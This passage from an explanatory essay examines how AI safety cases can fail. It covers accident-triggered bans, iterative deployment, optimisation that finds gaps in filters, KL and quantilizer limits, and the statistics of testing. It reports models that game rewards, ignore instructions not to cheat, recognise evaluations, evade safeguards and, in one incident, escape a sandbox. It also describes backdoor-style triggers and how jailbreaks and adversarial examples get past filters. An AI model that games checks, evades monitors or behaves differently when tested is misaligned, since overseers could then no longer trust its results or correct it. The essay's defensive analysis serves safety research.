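*AI Survival Stories* gives a reason to think s might be large. In its "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody then sees a reason to halt development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also give reasons to think s is smaller. A small accident is unlikely to lead to a ban on further research, and people will be tempted to blame human error or one fixable feature. They do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen.

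Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it would be permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also point out that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones, which would lower q. And there may be no early accident if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they never proposed causing accidents. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident occurs.

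Another commenter on the forum post objected that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause. A pause escapes the argument because it limits how much harm a failure can do, just as a climber who stops at four feet can fall only four feet. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support. Their argument works best against measures that let people use stronger systems without removing the dangerous exception. A safety case need not be such a measure, since reviewers can reject it.

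### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI takes the opposite view of early failures. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. With a sudden jump, developers could only practise for the decisive moment, for example by withholding a weak system, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. If progress is gradual, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so OpenAI releases systems in stages, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

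The long-running model that posted its results publicly is a good test of this policy. OpenAI found the problem during limited internal use, after its existing tests had missed it. The company suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

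This is evidence that a developer can learn from small failures, though OpenAI was assessing its own repairs on situations it already knew about. In Christiano's bound, limited access kept ρ low and the ability to suspend the model kept k short. The episode is less informative about a system that people could not suspend.

OpenAI also accepted a delay on 18 August 2026, when it paused some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and ABC News described the incident as an autonomous cyberattack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early signs that a forthcoming model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The pause counts against the idea that only a catastrophe would make a company change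 course. However, OpenAI was limiting only its own work, and the pause was much less than the lasting ban described in *AI Survival Stories*.

A response to a failure helps only if it deals with the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, argues that iteration can work when developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they patch one symptom after another, he says, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Successful patches could even remove the visible failures and leave the rare ones to occur in a stronger system, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne fear.

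### Which facts would decide

Gradual progress helps only if people can fix problems before AI systems become much more capable. Suppose the damage that AI systems could do doubles every six months. If finding and fixing a flaw takes two months, the potential damage grows by 26% in the meantime, but if it takes two years, the potential damage grows sixteenfold. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but developers can apply what they learned to a similar system only in the first. They could measure how long fixes take by recording when each flaw first appeared, when they noticed it and when a repair took effect.

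It also matters whether milder failures of the same kind come before serious ones. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects the hope that minor disasters will come first and win people over to safety. Investigators could test whether they come first by taking each serious failure in incident records and looking for earlier, milder versions that someone had reported. If most serious failures had them, the case for iterative deployment would be stronger, but even a few without them would weaken it a great deal, because one such failure could be irreversible.

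It is also useful to know whether repairs carry over to other incidents. A developer could fix a model using half of its known incidents and test it on the other half, then repeat the test on the next, stronger model. Success on both would suggest that the developer had found a cause. If the repairs worked only on the incidents used to make them, the clean record that followed would be weak evidence about new situations.

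None of these records could show that a milder failure will come before the first irreversible one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even if no milder failure has occurred. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

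## Why optimisation seeks out the exceptions

Safeguards usually stop most dangerous outputs but miss a few. How often those few cause harm depends on how the system chooses among the outputs that get through.

Suppose the engineering assistant M considers a million candidate plans for a project, and 100,000 of them are bad, meaning they would cause serious harm. A filter blocks 99.99% of the bad plans and none of the good ones, so 10 bad plans get through along with 900,000 good ones. If M picked a permitted plan at random, it would pick a bad one about once in 90,000 projects.

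But M ranks the plans by a score, such as how much money they save, and picks the top one. If the 10 bad plans save the most because they leave out costly protections, M picks a bad plan every time. Even if a filter blocked all but one of the bad plans, M would pick the one that got through.

A weaker search runs a smaller risk. If M picks the best of 1,000 permitted plans drawn at random, the chance that it picks a bad one is about 1.1%. With 90,000 draws, the chance is 63%. The filter and the plans are the same in each case, so a failure rate measured with a weak search doesn't predict the failure rate of a stronger one.

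This argument assumes that harmful plans score highest, and that assumption needs support. If scores were unrelated to harm, the top plan would be no more likely to be harmful than a random one.

### Why harmful plans can score highest

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that for most goals people could write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions and looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. His example is an AI told to fill a cauldron. Four buckets of water would be enough, but if the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, the highest-scoring plan floods the building.

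Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the score to extremes. If M's score counts only the cost of a bridge, every pound spent on drainage or fire protection lowers the score. The harmful plans score well because they save money by leaving out such protections.

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that a capable system does not automatically aim at what people meant. The second is that human values are too complicated for people to write down in full. If people could do that, the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted. The second premise is weaker for narrow tasks. An engineer might be able to list everything that matters about a short footbridge, but not about a project with a budget and a staff.

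Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, gives another reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is only loosely related to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone, and ordinary statistics can correct for much of the error. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. M's cost estimates might be accurate for every bridge anyone has built but badly wrong for the strange design with the lowest estimate. Checking the estimates against existing bridges would not reveal the problem.

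*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a version of this in experiments with language models. The models were trained to score well on a proxy reward, then judged by a separate "gold" reward that stood for the true goal. The gold reward began to fall when the proxy was optimised too much. The paper warns against extrapolating from its results, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose and later models might be able to.

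### Banning one plan at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a bad plan may not be enough. If a system searches for the plan that best meets some criterion and its developer blocks that plan, the next best may be a similar plan that the ban does not cover.

Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that aims to make people happy. Its programmers notice it planning to give people heroin and add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts researching a new one. They penalise giving people any drug by force, and it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise the drug. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider new options.

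In a naval wargame in the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that a damaged warship could swap places with a fuel tender at the back of the fleet. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that made it advantageous for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

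Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The system must search in a way that would promote a similar plan for the same reason. The domain must be too rich for people to describe all the similar plans. The developer must lack an exact definition of what counts as good. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares. Chess doesn't meet the third, because the rules define a win exactly. M meets both of these conditions once it accepts free text and can spend money.

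In the filter example, suppose the developer finds all 10 bad plans and bans each one individually. A stronger M then considers ten million new candidates, a tenth of which are bad, as before. About 100 new bad plans get through the filter, and the bans cover none of them.

### Constraints on the average

Developers can also build a limit on harm into training. In a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices, the system is trained to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit. For a language model, the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm. A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and the average cost across responses must not exceed zero.

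Suppose a model answers 100 requests, and its total harm score must not exceed zero. Ninety-nine answers score −1 each and one scores +99, so the model meets the constraint despite giving a very harmful answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". A model could lower its total by being needlessly cautious with harmless requests, and training for the highest reward would then favour harmful answers wherever they increase reward the most.

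Harmless answers can offset a catastrophe in an average only if the loss can be negative. The catastrophe detector described earlier returns 0 or 1, so they cannot offset one there, and a limit on the detector's average output is a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The 99 safe answers then add nothing to the total, the harmful one adds 99, and the average is 0.99, which exceeds the limit. While any violation remains, training increases the weight of the penalty, up to a cap.

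They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, by training two small language models with each method.

| Starting model | Training method | Average cost | Share of answers with cost ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
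| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF easily met the average limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that to 8.5%, a large improvement but still far from ruling out exceptions. These safety judgements also come from a learned cost model, which can be wrong. When GPT-4 judged the RePO-trained Alpaca on a largely different set of prompts, it rated only 72% of the answers safe.

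RePO stops safe answers from cancelling out unsafe ones, but it does not solve the problem of rare requests. Training estimates the penalty from batches of sampled requests, which will almost certainly not include a request that occurs once in ten billion.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average and argues that limiting every answer would require a worst-case search over all possible responses, which makes training brittle. It also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging. In the example with 100 requests, the average is zero, so the penalty would be too.

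### Staying close to a trusted model

A more general safeguard is to stop training from moving a model too far from one that already behaves acceptably. Developers usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives an output probability Q and the new model gives it probability P, the divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, in units called nats. The divergence rises a lot if a rare output becomes common, but only a little if it becomes slightly less rare, because the output still has little weight in the average.

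Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting a policy's divergence from the base model does not limit its average reward if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any target reward and any divergence limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays within the limit.

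The proof constructs such a policy by taking the outputs whose reward exceeds t and raising their total probability to c/t. Each has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

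Suppose the base model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10 and t = one million. The new policy raises the probability of these extreme outputs from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of ten trillion. The average reward rises by at least 10, while the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats, and choosing a larger t would not reduce it.

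The effect of extreme outputs depends on why their reward is so high. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can earn unlimited reward while doing no better than the base model. They call this catastrophic, meaning that all the benefit of training is lost, not that anyone is harmed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

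The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value grows without bound as the limit on divergence is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. However, they think errors in practice probably depend on the true value, and suggest this is why the 2022 experiments found overoptimisation. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when the reward has no heavy tail.

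The base model can also cause trouble. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent whose behaviour is kept close to that of a base model that has learned to predict trusted humans. They assume the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about the humans, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express, and updates on what it observes. They also assume that the reward is imperfect, that getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous, and that the agent is clever enough to do so.

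Adding a clause to any hypothesis about the humans can turn it into "they behave like this until event E, and then they maximise the reward". If E has never happened, the original and the altered version have predicted the data equally well, so the imitator cannot rule out the altered one and can only give it less weight for being longer. If the clause takes 30 extra bits of program, the altered version keeps about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent that waits for E and then maximises reward has a total divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, over the rest of its life.

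This holds even if the humans would never do such a thing. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

They looked for the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which they trained to play a teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of a student's replies, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum. The teacher had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and used much of it at the start to fall silent. The student then said nothing either, and the teacher kept receiving neutral scores while using almost no more of the budget. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

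Silence is a bad way to teach, but it isn't dangerous. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, and no real system can run the ideal imitator used in the proof.

A limit on KL divergence does rule out any action to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, because every policy with finite divergence must also give it zero. Cohen and colleagues propose using this property with a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the humans it imitates. It asks a human for help when these probabilities differ. If the true description of the humans is among those hypotheses, the imitator gives zero probability to anything they would never do.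 When they wrote, nobody knew a practical way to build such an imitator.

### Searching less hard

Another approach limits the search. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. The main guarantee, given in MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), is that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the base distribution.

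The proof is short. Let B(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be its cost, which is never negative and which the quantilizer need not know. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action that it keeps therefore has a probability of at most B(a)/q, and one that it discards has a probability of zero. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

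Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a.

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of sampling from the base distribution. In the filter example, suppose the base distribution is a random choice among the permitted plans. The top 1% contains about 9,000 plans, including all 10 bad ones, so the quantilizer picks a bad plan once in 900 projects, which is 100 times as often as random choice would. A full search picks a bad plan every time.

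The protection disappears as q gets smaller. With q = 0.00001, the quantilizer chooses among the top nine plans, all of them bad. But a larger q makes the quantilizer less useful. With q = 0.01, it does only about as well as the better results from a hundred tries at the base distribution. It also inherits the risks of that distribution. To keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a billion with q = 0.01, a developer needs a base distribution in which the chance is below one in 100 billion. Few developers could show that about human engineers, let alone about a model trained to imitate them.

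Long tasks weaken the guarantee further, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, each with a base probability of one in 1,000. The base distribution produces all three once in a billion attempts. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each step separately, it can make each one 100 times as likely, and the disaster then happens once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing whole plans at once would again limit the disaster to at most 100 times its base probability, but only if the quantilizer can foresee what follows from the first step.

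*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without this limit, rare benefits and disasters that the score misses can cancel out in the base distribution's average, much as safe and unsafe answers did above, and the quantilizer may keep the disasters and discard the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance.

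Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the score differed from the real aim. In every game, an agent trained to maximise the score exploited the difference and did worse on the real aim than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee.

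### How hard present systems search

These arguments are about systems that search hard for a high score, which present models do not always do. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports tests on tasks in which a model could raise its score only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. A pure maximiser would cheat in this way whenever it saw that doing so would raise its score. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cheated on fewer than 10%, although some models may have realised that they were being tested.

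Cheating is widespread. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes exploits that are becoming more complex and taking more steps. It also cites Thaman's finding that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

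A model that rarely cheats can still cause trouble if people select its best results, because those may include the cheats that worked. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the evaluation group looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 among runs with unusually high scores on a set of AI research tasks. METR then read every run in three families of tasks and found many more attempts, which the first search had missed because a lot of them had failed.

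Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1% of runs, and a successful cheat always scores higher than honest work. A company that runs the model 100 times and keeps the highest-scoring result will get a cheat 63% of the time. With 500 runs, this rises to 99%. Training that rewards the highest-scoring runs likewise pushes the model itself towards cheating. The optimiser in a safety case may therefore be the developer's own selection process, even when the model is nothing like a maximiser.

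### Bounded goals and weak constraints

A developer can also set a lower target. If M has to save at least 5% and picks at random among the plans that do, the chance of a bad plan depends on how many good plans qualify. With 450,000 good plans and the 10 bad ones, M picks a bad plan about once in 45,000 projects. The lower target helps a great deal here because M is equally likely to pick any plan that meets it.

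Yudkowsky doubts that a modest target is enough for a very capable agent. Suppose an agent filling a cauldron scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. If the agent maximises its expected score, it can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success has no such incentive, but it would accept a plan that floods the building just as readily. If an earlier stage of its planning optimises for anything, such as using little disk space, that stage might propose the flood first.

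These are only possibilities in thought experiments, and they show only that a developer has to look at how the whole system chooses, including the parts that generate the options. Limiting the reward can itself cause harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer caps the rewards of a share-trading agent, the agent has no reason to take account of huge losses.

Paul Christiano made a different objection in the comments on Arbital's page. He agreed that a system told to maximise something, with a list of ad hoc penalties, looked doomed, but he expected sensible researchers to build something else. Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives Christiano favoured would probably also maximise something at some point. Whether present models do so is partly an empirical question, and the selection of high-scoring runs suggests that a system can come to maximise something without anyone writing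 down a goal.

Several weak constraints may also work better than one strong one. Suppose M's plans must pass five filters that fail independently and each block 90% of bad plans. On average, one of the 100,000 bad plans should get through, compared with 10 for the single filter that blocked 99.99%. With ten filters the expected number is 0.00001, so in nearly every project even a perfect search would find no bad plan to pick. But the filters reject good plans too. If each wrongly blocks 5% of them, ten filters leave about 60%.

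If a larger search includes ten times as many bad candidates, it takes one more filter of this kind to keep the expected number of survivors the same. The agent described earlier, with 20 tools and ten steps, has about ten trillion possible sequences. If a tenth of them were bad, it would take 12 filters just to reduce the expected number of survivors to one.

It matters even more that the filters fail independently. If 10 of 100,000 bad plans have a feature that fools every filter, those 10 get through however many filters there are, and a search for the top score may find them. Some constraints also have no effect. MIRI's 2026 review reports that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their reasoning. A developer who relies on many weak filters therefore needs to measure how often they fail on the same plan. The test needs to use plans that a search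 has selected, because a bad plan drawn at random will rarely pass more than one or two filters.

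## What testing can and cannot rule out

A developer has to test several filters to learn how often they fail on the same plan, and most other claims about M also require testing. The best possible test result is a record with no failures.

### What a clean record shows

If M fails on each request with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

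(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

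After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on M's failure rate is still about three in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handled a billion requests would have about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A large AI company could run three billion requests in a few days, but judging the answers is harder. If the catastrophe detector C raises a false alarm once in a million answers, somebody has to investigate 3,000 false alarms. If C always misses one kind of catastrophe, a clean record is no evidence that the system avoids that kind, however many requests are tested.

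### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers had to deal with these numbers when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system that may fail on at most one ten-hour mission in a billion. Its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

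Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. Their observer starts from a kind of complete ignorance, which amounts to treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

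When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a failure-free period gives only an even chance of another equally long one. The chance of one nine times as long is one in ten. If M has passed 10,000 tests and is about to receive a billion requests, this observer gives it about one chance in 100,000 of handling them all without a failure.

Most engineers know more than that observer. They may have built similar systems before or followed a method with a good record, but their confidence then comes mainly from that knowledge and hardly from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but will test it for only 1,000. That person has to more or less believe the claim before the test begins.

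Fixing faults as testing finds them brings the same diminishing returns that Koopman expected from road testing. In one dataset that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, a command and control system had an estimated average time to failure of 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. Reaching 1,054 units, less than four times as long, took 74,364 units of testing, more than 11 times as much. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

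A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that it hadn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. A company that retrains M every month would have to start a new record each time or show that the retraining changed nothing that mattered.

Redundancy doesn't remove the need for an enormous test, because developers still have to show that the redundant parts rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. With one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To show that it is below one in a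 billion, the engineers would have to show that each pair of versions fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly. A developer who stacks filters around M has the same problem. Testing can show that the filters often fail together, but it would take an enormous test to show that they almost never do.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message of their earlier work still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also complained that people wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim was credible. What an engineer can claim depends on the system and the evidence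 available about it.

### Same distribution, independent trials

The rule of three assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the requests M will receive in use, and that the trials are independent.

Testing can still bound the failure rate in use when the distribution of inputs differs slightly from the one tested. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With three billion tests without a failure and w = 1,000, the bound weakens from one in a billion to one in a million. But if people send M anything that the test distribution could never have produced, w is infinite and this bound no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site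 from its reliability at the other.

Testers cannot produce some of the inputs that could make a model misbehave. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers cannot find them. If someone publishes the factors years later, they could appear in the model's input and trigger the misbehaviour. In a cruder version, the model misbehaves only from a date later than the tests.

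A model that was trying to pass its tests could look for any difference between the tests and real use. Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations.

Even a model that could not tell tests from use might misbehave at random, and by chance pass every test and misbehave only in use. Suppose it faces n tests and then m uses, and behaves well each time with probability q. It passes every test with probability qⁿ and misbehaves at least once in use with probability 1 − qᵐ. The chance that it does both is greatest when qᵐ = n/(n + m). With this q and as many uses as tests, the model passes half the time, and half of the models that pass later misbehave. If there are 100 tests for every use, a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of misbehaving. With 10,000 tests and a billion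 uses, it almost always passes and almost always misbehaves later. The chance of no misbehaviour in use, n/(n + m), is the same as for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer.

Testing can restrain even a deceptive model if the model cannot recognise a test and the developer tests it far more than people use it, but a popular general system meets neither condition.

Tests can also fail to be independent because they are too similar. Suppose a developer takes 100 tasks and words each in 100 ways, giving 10,000 tests. If M responds to all the wordings of a task alike, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.03%. Similarly, ten thousand five-minute tests are not evidence of what an agent does after a month of work, when it has accumulated notes, permissions and half-finished jobs.

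A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer used the tests to choose which version to release. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of M, each bad enough to have only a 5% chance of a clean record, and releases the first one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Searching for failures

Testers can run an adversarial search, in which people or programs look for inputs that make the system fail, rather than wait for failures to turn up. The description x* in the earlier example occurred once in ten billion requests, but an engineer who knew how bridges collapse might think of it in an afternoon. In adversarial training, developers add the failures they find to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the search.

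A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a clean random sample. It gives no bound like 3/n, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. A developer could estimate this by planting 20 known faults in M and counting how many the testers catch. Catching 19 would be good evidence that the testers can find similar faults, but weak evidence that they can find kinds nobody thought to plant.

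Christiano's doubt about adversarial training is that using a system also uncovers failures, and that use goes on for much longer than the developer's search. As an illustration, he supposed that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, so each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. If use of the system amounts to a million times as much searching as the developer did, it will reveal about 20 failures that the developer missed, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and doubling the developer's search time would find only one of them.

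A system may have only a limited number of kinds of failure. If it had exactly 12, a long enough search would find them all. But the developer would need a reason to believe that there were no others, because a search can stop finding new kinds whether or not any remain.

Flaws in models' safeguards have become harder to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. One model generation later, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. That would deter a casual user, but not a strongly motivated one with a couple of days to spare.

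### The injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out how reliable adversarial training could make a system on one simple task. Christiano had proposed the project. The team took a language model that continued stories by one sentence and tried to stop it from writing sentences in which a character was injured. They chose injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people could recognise an injury, although nobody could define one exactly.

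A second, smaller model acted as a filter. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, estimated the probability that the fourth introduced an injury, and blocked it if the estimate was too high. The researchers first trained it on 166,210 examples from fan fiction, which contractors had labelled by hand. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the filter would pass.
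- GPT-3 paraphrased examples that had worked, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's estimate and suggested replacements.

The researchers set the filter's limit at an estimated injury probability of about 0.2%, which was strict enough to block about a quarter of harmless sentences. People judging the stories still liked the filtered ones almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

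*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* measured its filter's reliability in two ways, and the results differed. The first measure used a random sample of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The filter missed two of those before adversarial training and two after it. The second measure was the time a contractor needed to find a new failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
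|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random sample could not have shown much improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate as high as one in 390, or several times lower than the observed rate. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling was a very expensive way to compare filters this reliable. The contractors' times, a more informative measure, doubled. On Christiano's illustrative assumption, one would expect fixing a single failure to double them.

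The remaining failures also seemed milder, though that judgement came from one researcher who rated ten examples per filter without knowing which filter each had fooled. Examples that fooled the final filter usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training had probably mostly left existing weaknesses in place rather than created new ones.

A few months later, Redwood Research published a harsher account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that they had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and that they "fell well short of that target". They also regretted the overly positive tone of their first announcement. After the paper came out, one of them used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Finding it took about 40 minutes, and the filter put the probability of an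 injury at 0.10%, below the limit.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The filter would then be more likely to flag text that looked like a contractor's attack, but no better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The contractors' instructions had made this worse. Contractors had to push the filter's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been cut the day before. As a result, the training data contained few of the blatant injuries that mattered most. The researchers had also updated the filter only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks.

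None of this proves that adversarial training cannot work, as the team acknowledged. They attributed some of the outcome to their own choices. The filter was a small model that often failed to understand the story, and a larger one would have done better. They proposed moving to tasks in which a system needs skill to cause a catastrophe. A filter can miss an injury because it misunderstands the story, but hacking into a data centre takes skill, and a system with that skill should find it easy to refrain. Christiano similarly distinguishes failures of competence from failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm, and he is more hopeful about eliminating the second kind.

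That hope is reasonable but covers only part of a safety case. M could also cause a disaster by mistake if it controlled something dangerous enough.

### Attacking without a real input

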